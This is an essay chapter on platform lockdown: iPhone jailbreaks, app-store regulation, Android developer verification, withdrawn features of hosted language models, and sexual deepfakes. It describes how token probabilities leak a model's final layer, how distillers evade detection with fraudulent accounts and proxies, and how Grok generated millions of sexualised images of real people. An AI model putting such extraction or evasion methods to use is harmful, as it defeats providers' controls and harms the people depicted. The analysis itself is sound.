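Jailbreaking exposed owners to abuse. In November 2009 a worm spread among jailbroken iPhones whose owners had installed a remote-access program and left its default password unchanged. It only replaced the wallpaper with a picture of the singer Rick Astley, but a second worm soon tried to steal from customers of a Dutch bank. Phones with Apple's signature check intact were immune to both. But the flaws that jailbreakers used were already in everyone's phone. In August 2010 the website JailbreakMe could jailbreak an iPhone once its owner visited and swiped a slider, and a criminal could have used the same flaw to install spyware. Apple fixed it in about ten days.

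Jailbreaks later became rarer. Apple had strengthened the phone's defences and supplied many of the missing features, and the flaws that jailbreaks relied on had become valuable. In 2015 Zerodium, a company that buys and sells software flaws, offered $1 million for a way to jailbreak an iPhone remotely. As with the Xbox One, it is hard to tell how much of the decline came from better security and how much from weaker demand.

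In July 2010 the Librarian of Congress granted an exemption for phone jailbreaking, over Apple's objections. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids people to break technical locks on copyrighted works, but the Librarian can grant exemptions, which lapse unless renewed about every three years. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had asked for this one, which covered people who jailbroke their phones to run lawfully obtained programs. Apple had argued that jailbreaking infringed its copyright and could help hackers disrupt mobile networks. The Copyright Office, which advises on these requests, noted that a jailbreak altered fewer than 50 bytes out of more than 8 million. It also thought copyright law was the wrong means for Apple to control which programs people ran.

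The Librarian has renewed the phone exemption ever since, most recently in October 2024, and extended it to tablets in 2015. In 2012 the Librarian refused an exemption for game consoles, largely because of piracy. The phone exemption protects the person who breaks the lock, but the law still bans supplying the tools to do it, and Apple is free to keep fixing the flaws that jailbreaks need. So only technically skilled owners can use the exemption without help, and only while somebody knows of a working flaw.

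### Other app stores in Europe

The European Union went further with the Digital Markets Act, which from March 2024 required Apple to allow other app stores on the iPhone. Apple may keep safeguards that are strictly necessary to protect the phone. Its main safeguard is notarization, a reduced form of app review in which Apple scans an app for malware, has an employee check that it works as described, and then signs it. European iPhones therefore still run only programs that Apple has checked and signed, and Apple can still revoke them.

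Notarization is supposed to leave out questions of taste and business. In February 2025 the rival store AltStore began offering a pornography app that Apple had notarized, though Apple complained publicly about it. But the boundary isn't always clear. In June 2024 Apple refused to notarize UTM, which lets an iPhone imitate an old PC, under a rule against apps that download and run new code. It approved a version the following month. Such a rule restricts much more than malware, since the ability to run unreviewed code is much of what makes a computer generative.

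Apple's fees also limited the opening. Developers who accepted the new terms owed 50 euro cents for each user's first installation in a year, beyond the first million. A free app with ten million European users would owe €4.5 million a year, enough to ruin many developers. Apple soon exempted developers with no revenue. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how developers told customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and in June Apple announced that it would replace the installation fee with a 5 per cent commission on digital sales. The software company MacPaw closed its alternative app store in February 2026 and blamed Apple's complicated and changing terms.

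The law still affected Apple's rules outside Europe. In April 2024 Apple lifted its worldwide ban on console emulators, less than two weeks before AltStore opened in Europe with an emulator on offer. No new finding that emulators were safer had preceded the change. Japan passed a similar law, and Apple allowed other app stores there in December 2025.

### Epic v. Apple

The American case has mostly concerned payment. Epic Games sued in 2020 after Apple removed Epic's game Fortnite from the App Store (Constantin, 2026, *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding*). Epic had added its own payment option to avoid Apple's 30 per cent commission, and also wanted the right to run a rival store on the iPhone. In 2021 the trial judge let Apple keep its exclusive store and its payment system inside apps. She accepted evidence that customers valued the privacy and security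 Apple said it was protecting, which gives some support to Zittrain's view that buyers will choose a closed device. But she ruled that Apple broke Californian law by forbidding developers to tell customers about other ways to pay, and ordered it to allow links to them.

An appeal ruling of December 2025, reprinted with Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), describes how Apple responded. Apple considered either charging no commission on purchases made through links but restricting the links' wording and placement, or dropping most of the restrictions and charging 27 per cent. After studying what each plan would cost, it combined the 27 per cent commission with the restrictions. Its usual commission was 30 per cent, and processing a payment elsewhere cost a developer more than the 3 per cent saved, so a sale through a link would normally cost the developer more than one through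 Apple's system.

The restrictions made links unattractive to customers too. A developer could show a link only once, in one of five set wordings and without a visible button around it. Anyone who tapped it saw a warning that Apple was not responsible for privacy or security on the site. In messages quoted by the trial judge, an Apple employee recommended the phrase "external website" because it sounded scary. Apple also estimated how many customers would have to abandon the purchase before a developer lost money by offering the link. At a hearing in May 2024, Apple had no evidence that any large developer would accept the terms.

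In April 2025 the judge found Apple in contempt and barred any commission on linked purchases. The appeal court upheld the contempt finding but thought a permanent ban on commissions went too far. According to Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026), Apple may eventually charge for the costs necessary to support links, once the trial court approves a rate. In August 2026 Apple proposed 15 per cent for most apps, 10 per cent for subscription renewals and some partner programmes, and 5 per cent for small businesses. Epic says Apple's own figures support a rate of zero. Until the court decides, American developers pay Apple nothing on linked purchases.

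The Supreme Court agreed in June 2026 to decide whether a judge can hold a company in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an order that never mentioned the conduct at issue. It will hear argument on 11 January 2027, according to the docket, *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026). If Apple wins, it will probably have more freedom to charge, but it would still have to allow the links. Neither outcome would let Americans install iPhone apps from another store.

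### Malware on iPhones and Android phones

At the trial, Apple argued its case on security by comparing the iPhone with more open systems. Craig Federighi, its head of software, said that the Mac had an unacceptable amount of malware and that iPhones would be overrun if they worked the same way. In response to a claim that iPhones and Android phones were about equally secure, he cited a report from Nokia, which sells equipment to mobile networks, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Craig Federighi* (2021). Apple later said that Nokia's figures showed 15 to 47 times as many malware infections on Android phones as on iPhones.

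Nokia looked for signs of malware in network traffic and reported what share of the infected devices ran each system. In its 2020 report, Android phones made up about 27 per cent of infected devices and iPhones 1.7 per cent, a ratio of nearly 16 to 1. The world had roughly three Android phones for every iPhone, so an Android phone was perhaps five times as likely to be infected. Nokia's figures cover only the networks that used its product and the malware it could recognise.

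James Mickens, a computer scientist who testified for Epic, called the two systems "roughly equivalent" in their susceptibility to malware, Courthouse News reported. He and Federighi could both be right, because systems with similar defences can have different numbers of infections. Mickens stressed that the sandbox limits what a malicious app can do, however the app was installed. Federighi's best answer is that many scams persuade the owner to grant permission, and then the sandbox doesn't help much. A human reviewer might notice that a torch app doesn't need to read text messages.

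Apple's app review has also failed. In 2015 criminals circulated a doctored copy of Xcode, the program developers use to build iPhone apps. Developers who used it unknowingly put malicious code into their own apps, and Apple approved the apps. According to emails produced at the Epic trial, 128 million customers were affected. EFF (2022) argued in a brief supporting Epic that Apple applied its policies too inconsistently for courts to give its security argument any weight, and that notarization would offer comparable security without blocking competitors.

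The comparison therefore supports the claim that iPhones have had fewer infections, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the exclusive store. Many Android phones are cheap models that stop receiving security updates early, and most phones in China lack Google's store. European iPhones may be a better test, because they run the same system as American ones but accept other stores. But Apple still notarizes apps there, and the new stores have been small, so a low infection rate would be little evidence of how safe iPhones would be with no checks.

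### Google's checks on developers

Android let owners sideload apps, that is, install them from outside the official store, but always with warnings and only after they changed a setting. Google gradually added malware scans and limits on what sideloaded apps could do. The main abuse Google wanted to stop was a scam in which a caller pretends to be from a bank or the police and talks the victim into installing an app. The app then reads the bank's security codes or takes control of the screen. Singapore's police counted about 1,900 scams using malware in 2023, with losses of at least S$34 million.

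In 2024 Google began a trial in Singapore that blocked the installation of apps downloaded through web browsers, messaging apps and similar sources if they asked for certain sensitive permissions. Google later extended it to 185 markets and reported blocking 266 million risky installation attempts in 2025, involving 872,000 different apps. That is about one attempt for every ten or eleven of the 2.8 billion devices covered. This total is a poor measure of fraud because the block depends on where an app comes from and which permissions it requests, so the count may include harmless apps and repeated attempts by the same person.

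Google (2025) announced a broader measure in August 2025. Every app would have to come from a verified developer before anyone could install it on a certified Android device, meaning one that ships with Google's services. Developers must show who they are, list their apps and prove that they hold the keys used to sign those apps. Google compared this to an airport identity check, which is separate from the bag search. Google does not review the apps as part of verification, so the process resembles the driver signing that Microsoft introduced on Windows. The aim is to stop criminals from returning under another name after Google removes their apps.

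In support, Google said its analysis had found "over 50 times more malware" from internet-sideloaded sources than on Google Play. It published no method with the announcement and did not specify whether it had compared apps, installations or infected phones. The ratio depends on which of these is counted. In its security report for 2018, Google found harmful apps on 0.08 per cent of phones that used only Play and on 0.68 per cent of phones that also installed apps from elsewhere, a ratio of about eight. Google also uses "internet-sideloaded" to mean sources such as browsers and messaging apps, so the figure does not show how safe a curated alternative store would be.

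A high rate of malware outside Play does not prove that anonymity causes it. Google already verified developers on Play and had required a business identification number there since August 2023. Malwarebytes' *Developer verification* (2025) says Google credited this requirement with reducing abuse. Yet BGR's *Google Will Make Installing Third-Party Android Apps Safer* pointed out that security researchers found another batch of malicious apps on Play the same month Google announced its plan. Criminals can use stolen or borrowed identities. Verification should make it slower and more expensive for repeat offenders to return, which may make it worthwhile, but it does little to stop a first attack.

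F-Droid, a volunteer-run catalogue of open-source Android apps, had the most to lose. It builds many apps from their published code and signs them itself. It said it couldn't make all the original developers register with Google, and that registering the apps in its own name would amount to taking them over. F-Droid called the plan an "existential threat", according to Keep Android Open, a campaign against it. The campaign objects that people who bought their phones because Android was open could no longer share an app with friends without Google's approval.

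Developer verification applies to phones running Android 7, released in 2016, or later, and Google delivers it through a service that installs itself automatically. Because it reaches phones that people already own, it is the clearest lockdown in the phone market. 9to5Google quoted Google's assurance that developers would have "the same freedom" to distribute apps directly. Developers can still choose which store to use, but they now have to register with Google to distribute their apps normally.

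But the campaign is wrong to warn that there will be "no opt-out". In November 2025, after the complaints, Google promised experienced users a way to install unregistered apps. Simons (2026) describes the process in *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January*. The owner turns on a setting meant for developers, confirms that nobody is pressuring them, restarts the phone and waits 24 hours. They can then allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely. The wait is deliberately inconvenient, because a scammer would have to keep a frightened victim persuaded overnight. Owners can avoid it by installing apps from a computer with Android's developer tools, and IT-Online notes that phones without Google's services are exempt from the rules.

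As a further concession, Google offered students and hobbyists free accounts that needed no government identity document and let them share apps with up to 20 devices (*Android developer verification*, 2026). It has since raised the limit to 50. Still, 82 per cent of respondents to a poll reported in Keverenge's *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (2026) thought the new procedure was overkill or made Android less open. The respondents were readers of an Android news site, who are unlikely to be typical of phone owners.

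Google began enforcing developer verification on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, but only for apps installed through seven participating stores, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store. The original plan had covered every app. This first phase is unlikely to show whether verification reduces fraud, because Google had argued that the worst malware is installed from outside app stores. Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, reports that Google will begin extending the rule to all countries in January 2027, starting with the same stores and adding every other source over several months.

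Google says that registered apps already account for more than 99 per cent of Android installations. Very little will change for most owners. But the figure counts installations, so it mainly reflects popular apps, while generativity depends on programs that nobody uses yet. A hobbyist whose app spreads beyond 50 devices will have to complete full verification or send new users through the 24-hour wait.

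### Security and commercial motives

Mac owners can still install programs from the web, with notarization as a check, even though Apple's Craig Federighi said the Mac wasn't secure enough. Malware alone therefore doesn't determine how closed a system is. Mac users had depended on such programs for decades and would have lost them if Apple had closed the Mac, the same problem that made Windows RT fail. The iPhone was closed from the start, so Apple never had to take such programs away from its users.

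Apple's payment rules are easier to explain by its commissions than by the risk of card theft. Apple takes no commission on physical goods, and shopping and taxi apps have long collected card details themselves. A dishonest seller can steal a card number as easily from someone buying shoes as from someone buying a virtual costume in Fortnite, yet Apple restricted payments only where it earned a commission. Competition from other phones had not ended this arrangement when courts and regulators intervened.

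Google's motives are harder to judge. Scams preceded its verification plan, and officials in the affected countries welcomed it, so abuse explains the plan better than it explains any of Apple's rules. Google also had a commercial reason to want influence over apps outside its store. Less than four weeks before the announcement, an appeal court had upheld an order, won by Epic in a separate case, to open Google Play to competitors. But verification does little to hinder a company like Epic, which can register in minutes and pays Google no commission on apps it distributes itself. It has a much greater effect on small developers who don't want Google to know their names. Some of them write unofficial YouTube players that remove the advertisements Google depends on for revenue, and others may write apps like ICEBlock, which a government wants removed.

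## Hosted language models since 2019: what was opened and what was withdrawn

Google began to restrict Android after years of scams. The companies behind the leading language models instead kept their models on their own servers before anyone had abused them on a large scale, then gradually gave more people access. Most of what they have withdrawn since 2024 could help a rival copy a model.

### GPT-2's staged release

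In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any text plausibly. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word in eight million web pages. OpenAI had published the weights of its previous model, as AI researchers usually did. This time it released only a version about a twelfth of the full size and withheld the training data and training code.

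In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was worried about fake news articles, impersonation, spam and abuse on social media. These were predictions, because hardly anyone outside OpenAI had used the full model. OpenAI also acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce its work, and hoped mainly to gain time to discuss the risks. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) described a largely negative reaction among academics who work on language, including complaints that OpenAI only wanted publicity.

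OpenAI at first promised only to revisit its decision in six months. In May, MIT Technology Review reported, it switched to a "staged release", publishing larger versions at intervals while selected research partners studied the full model. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month and one with 774 million in August. By then OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two graduate students also published their own full-sized copy in August, trained with about $50,000 of computing.

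OpenAI's partners reported mixed findings. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of generated text out of ten. The full model scored 6.91 and the 774-million-parameter version, which was already public, scored 6.72. The small difference made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. This is an early example of reasoning about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible. The Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but the company thought the detector was too unreliable to use alone.

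OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model because it expected abuse, then released it within nine months, in November 2019, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The company couldn't see what people did with downloaded copies, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that GPT-2 was harmless. Staged release works only while the unreleased weights stay secret. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first offered it as a hosted model.

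### GPT-3 and the end of its waiting list

OpenAI published GPT-2 but offered its successor, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, only through a programming interface. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: selling access would help pay for research, the models were too large and expensive for most outsiders to run, and OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily if it controlled access.

The cost of running GPT-3 explains why OpenAI built a hosted service, but not why it withheld the weights, since it could have offered both. The remaining reasons are revenue and the power to revoke access. Either is a good reason to withhold the weights, so we can't tell from the decision which mattered more. Three months later OpenAI (2020) licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products, so it was willing to give a large commercial partner broader access.

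OpenAI broke with the practice of publishing weights when it hosted GPT-3, though this withdrew nothing that outsiders already had. The controls were strict at first. Developers had to apply for a private beta, and OpenAI reviewed each product before launch, asking who would use it and how freely they could generate text. Researchers could apply through a separate programme, which received tens of thousands of applications and initially admitted very few people.

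OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021, after 17 months. OpenAI (2021) credited better safeguards, including models that followed instructions more reliably and a free content filter. OpenAI also had competitors by then, though it did not cite competition as a reason. AI21 Labs had opened a similarly large hosted model to the public in August, and the volunteer group EleutherAI had published the weights of a smaller one in June. Developers in some countries, including Cuba, Iran and Russia, still couldn't sign up, according to AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021).

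*Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people or groups who tried to misuse GPT-3. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found spam promoting dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. It had limited the length of GPT-3's answers to make long propaganda articles harder to write. When it tested longer answers with a few customers, it found the limit had made little difference to how often people broke the rules.

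OpenAI opened GPT-3 even though it had found abuse. It could do this because hosting the model lets the company remove one customer without restricting the others. OpenAI was moving from approval beforehand toward removal afterwards, which Grimmelmann and Ohm considered less harmful to generativity.

OpenAI continued to loosen access after that. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT free to the public, and in August 2025 it published gpt-oss, its first language models with downloadable weights since GPT-2. The gpt-oss release followed the success of R1, a downloadable model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Soon after R1's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been on the wrong side of history about publishing its models. Competition seems to have contributed more to the return of downloadable weights than any finding that they were safe.

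### Token probabilities

The first important feature that OpenAI and Google restricted was developers' access to the scores a language model uses to choose its words. The model scores every token (a word or part of one) in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Developers could request the probabilities of the most likely tokens. They could also use a "logit bias" to raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for example to force the answer into a fixed format.

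Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that these features leaked part of the model. The model's last step multiplies a list of *h* internal numbers by a matrix **W** to produce a score for each token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than *h*. GPT-4's has about 100,000 tokens, while *h* is typically a few thousand. Because every set of scores is computed from only *h* numbers, the scores can vary in only *h* independent directions, no matter how many sets an outsider collects. Counting those directions gives *h*, the width of the model. The same data also reveal **W**, except for an unknown change of coordinates.

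The researchers recovered this matrix from two of OpenAI's small models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. Finding the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 cost about $200 for one and $800 for the other, and they estimated that recovering each version's matrix would cost ten times as much. They had OpenAI's permission, one of them worked at OpenAI, and they deleted the data afterwards. The matrix is a single layer, which is a small part of a model, and they knew of no obvious way to extend the method to other layers.

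Before publication, both OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the method or make it more expensive. Any such defence also makes the interface less useful to honest users. Researchers had used logit bias to control a model's output and even to imitate fine-tuning, and random noise would make the scores less useful. OpenAI had made a similar change in 2023, when it stopped developers from combining token probabilities with an option that repeated the prompt in the answer.

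With the 2024 changes, OpenAI and Google mainly protected information about their products, so the case resembles Nintendo's lockout chip more than the Windows firewall. The companies were not responding to criminal misuse or customer requests. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of knowing one layer, though they thought it might help with other attacks on the model.

### Distillation

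Carlini and colleagues left open whether their method was more dangerous than distillation, which is simpler. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model, called the teacher, discards the poor answers and trains its own model, called the student, on the rest. In the version Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities, which carry more information than the chosen word alone. The student can also learn from plain text, and for problems with several steps this works better if the text includes the teacher's reasoning, because the student can learn to imitate the steps.

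AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using answers to build competing models, but the companies cannot easily tell when someone does. A request to repair a faulty program looks the same whether the customer needs the program or wants the answer as a training example. Thousands of similar prompts aren't proof either, because businesses send them to test products and researchers send them to compare models.

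A careful distiller can also spread the work over many accounts. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese laboratories had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. Google reported an attack on its Gemini model that used 100,000 queries, a small number for a popular service.

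Providers can look for groups of accounts that behave alike, but this requires comparing many customers' requests. Carlini and colleagues warned that pooling requests creates privacy risks and that attackers can often evade this kind of detection.

### Hidden reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and showed users only a summary of the reasoning. The company said in its announcement that it wanted to check the unedited reasoning for signs that the model was manipulating users. It therefore did not want to train the model to make this text presentable, and did not want customers to see it raw. It also cited competitive advantage.

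OpenAI had never shown users o1's reasoning, but Google and Anthropic began showing less than they had before. In May 2025, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro's full reasoning with summaries, and developers complained that they could no longer see why a prompt had failed. The same month, Anthropic began to summarise the longer reasoning of its new Claude models, after showing an earlier model's in full. It offered the complete text to developers who contacted its sales team.

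People who wanted to read a model's full reasoning could still use R1, which showed all of it and could run on their own hardware. Its release also put pressure on OpenAI, which began to show more detailed summaries in February 2025. Summaries are an imperfect defence against distillation, because someone training another model on the outputs can ask for an explanation of the steps as part of the answer.

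### Identity and ownership checks

In April 2025 OpenAI introduced checks on organisations that used its programming interface. A representative had to show a government identity document from a supported country, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI justified the checks by saying that a small minority of developers deliberately broke its usage rules. But it also required them for access to summaries of its models' reasoning, which are useful for training a rival model and of little use for spamming, so the company was probably also concerned about others copying its models.

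In September 2025, Anthropic tightened its ban on sales to customers in China and some other countries, which Chinese groups had been able to avoid by buying access through subsidiaries elsewhere. The new rule excluded any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in a country under the ban. A Singapore business with a Chinese parent lost access even if it used Claude only to answer customers' questions.

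Anthropic gave both security and competitive reasons for the rule. It said companies subject to Chinese law could be forced to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and could use Claude for military purposes or distil it and compete with American companies. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

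### The accusations of September 2026

The US government took up the companies' complaints in April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. In July he accused Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, of using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3, a powerful downloadable model. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers objected to the lack of evidence and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

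Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reported the reply of a Moonshot employee, Randy Xia. He said Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that his company must have set a Guinness record by training a new leading model in 15 days. Anthropic had first launched Fable 5 on 9 June, before its temporary shutdown, so Moonshot had about five weeks. That is still too short to build such a model from nothing, but a developer can add another model's answers in the last stage of training, so Xia's timeline does not rule out distillation.

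The most detailed accusation came on 8 September, when three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies allegedly hid their requests behind cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", and allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

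The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development, which is the hardest of their claims to establish. But in a Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The investigation drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. So there is good evidence that Chinese developers distil American models, but much less that their success depends on it.

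Some details in the advisory are also inconsistent. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 appeared. The agencies also list OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although anyone can download that model and its licence allows almost any use. These errors don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to treat every item on the list as established.

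Four of the six companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press (*China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, ABC News, 2026). China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. The commerce ministry said that American companies also used distillation, a common technique, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026) complained in the state newspaper Global Times that the agencies had provided no evidence (*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry's charge of a double standard has some merit, but it doesn't answer the allegation about fraudulent accounts, because using a common technique can still break a contract.

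### The response to distillation

The government had already promised in the April memo to share information about distillation with American AI companies and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International. Lawfare doubted the plan would worry Chinese laboratories much. In September the agencies advised providers to watch for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one person would generate. They also wanted model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they saw. The US government tightened its chip rules in November.

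The agencies' most troubling recommendation was that providers "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the student model learns less. This has an advantage over closing the account, because a distiller who doesn't notice has no reason to open another. But providers will sometimes suspect the wrong customer, and a business that receives slightly worse answers, unlike one that loses its account, may never know it has reason to complain. Researchers who test models with thousands of systematic prompts are especially likely to look suspicious, and altered answers would spoil their results.

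This use of a tether is much subtler than Sony's removal of Linux from the PlayStation 3, because Sony's customers knew what they had lost.

### Protection from harm and protection from rivals

Distillation can make AI more dangerous as well as cheaper, because a student model may learn its teacher's abilities without its refusals. If the student's developer then publishes the weights, nobody can monitor how people use them. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that Chinese military researchers had trained defence systems on output from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Papers and patents don't show that the army uses such systems, but the security concern is not just an excuse for suppressing competition.

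Still, OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms cover much more than dangerous copies. An American start-up that distilled Claude and preserved every safeguard could still break Anthropic's terms by competing with the company. Kratsios's memo also mixed concerns about competition and safety. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that he objected first that distillers could match American models at a fraction of the cost, and then that they could remove guardrails. The guardrails he mentioned were meant to keep answers politically neutral and truthful, which has little to do with weapons or hacking.

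Anthropic's ownership rule is better evidence of a security motive, because it also excluded paying customers that had no plans to build a rival model. But Anthropic may have found it easier to exclude all Chinese-owned companies than to work out which of them were distilling. Either security or competition would be enough reason to exclude a company like Alibaba, which answers to the Chinese government and develops competing models.

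## Image generators and sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes are realistic fake images of real people naked or in sexual poses. They harm people who may never have used the model that made them, whereas distillation mainly harms the company that owns the model. Companies able to prevent sexual deepfakes often earn nothing by doing so. People have made these images with both downloadable and hosted models, so we can compare what controls on each kind of model achieved.

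### Stable Diffusion

The London company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator with downloadable weights, on 22 August 2022. OpenAI's rival DALL-E 2 was a hosted model that blocked nudity, but Stable Diffusion could run on a user's own gaming PC. Stable Diffusion generates an image by removing random noise in steps, guided by a written description. It can also regenerate part of an existing photograph, which lets users turn a picture of a clothed woman into a fake nude with her real face.

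Stability AI included two safeguards. The licence banned harassment and other abuse, and a filter blacked out pictures it classified as sexual. Users could disable the filter by changing a line or two of code, and the company had no way to see who did.

In November 2022 Stability AI tried a safeguard that users couldn't simply switch off. It used an automatic classifier to remove probable sexual images from the training data for version 2 of Stable Diffusion, because a model trained on few images of naked bodies draws them badly. The company's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, argued that an open model shouldn't be able to draw both children and sex. Version 2 also had a new component for interpreting prompts, which recognised the names of fewer celebrities and living artists.

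Many users complained angrily that the new model drew people worse and had lost their favourite styles. Two weeks later Stability AI released version 2.1 with a looser filter, explaining that the earlier filter had thrown out too many harmless pictures of people.

People could still use the earlier versions after version 2 came out, so it was not a lockdown and did little to stop abuse. Many stayed with version 1.5, which Stability AI's partner Runway had published that October. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found more than 1,000 known images of child sexual abuse in the dataset used to train these models. In August 2024, Runway deleted version 1.5 from its page on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing AI models, but other people had copies and the model is still easy to find.

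### Civitai and the payment companies

People also modified the old versions. A method called LoRA lets someone train a small add-on file on a couple of dozen photos of a person. Anyone who loads the file with the main model can then generate images of that person in any scene. Civitai, an American site for sharing such files, became the main place to find them.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 800 Stable Diffusion variants on Civitai that imitated real people, compared with 11 on Hugging Face. Users had downloaded similar variants of Flux, a newer model, more than 700,000 times. Only 3.7 per cent of all Stable Diffusion variants on the two sites were explicitly meant for sexual images, and 127 variants were both sexual and imitations of real people. The last figure understates the danger, because a user can combine a variant that imitates an actress with one that generates sexual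 images. Still, a ban on sharing all variants would mostly affect people who are not making sexual deepfakes.

Payment companies changed Civitai faster than any regulator did, though they were slow to act at first. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* had earlier criticised the payment company Stripe for serving sites that produced non-consensual sexual images. 404 Media's *Civitai is banning AI generated incest and diapers* reports that in spring 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned depictions of incest and several fetishes and made content showing real people harder to find. Its card processor still cut the site off from 23 May.

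On 22 May Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person. Its notice, *Policy Update* (2025), said the removal had to be finished that week as a condition for continuing talks with specialist payment companies. The ban covered harmless portraits as well as pornography. Civitai also blamed new US and European laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, but no law had set the one-week deadline.

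Users saved many of the models before they disappeared. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face in an organised effort. Others moved to Tensor.Art, a similar site, which had announced comparable restrictions by July 2025, again because of payment processors.

This shows that the files moved, but not how many fakes people made with them afterwards. The ban probably made abuse harder for beginners. Civitai had generated images on its own computers for users who paid in its currency, Buzz, so people without a powerful graphics card lost more than people who could run the models at home.

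### Grok's images on X

Elon Musk's company xAI was loosening its rules while Civitai was tightening its own. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which maps the technologies behind such images, cites a May 2025 report that Grok, xAI's chatbot, would digitally undress women in public replies on X, Musk's social network. That summer xAI added an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content. In late December, a new editing feature made it easy for X users to ask Grok to alter someone's photo, and Grok's account posted the result publicly.

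On 31 December Musk shared an AI-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked some of the results by hand. At least 41 per cent were sexualised images of women, or about 1.8 million of the total.

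The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified 65 per cent of a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period as sexualised, which implies about three million sexualised images over that period. Its figure is higher partly because it included men and children. It also counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, and it didn't assess whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. A third count, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), found people in minimal clothing in 53 per cent of more than 20,000 images.

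The Center's sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This treats the estimate as a minimum and assumes that every sexualised image meets the legal definition.

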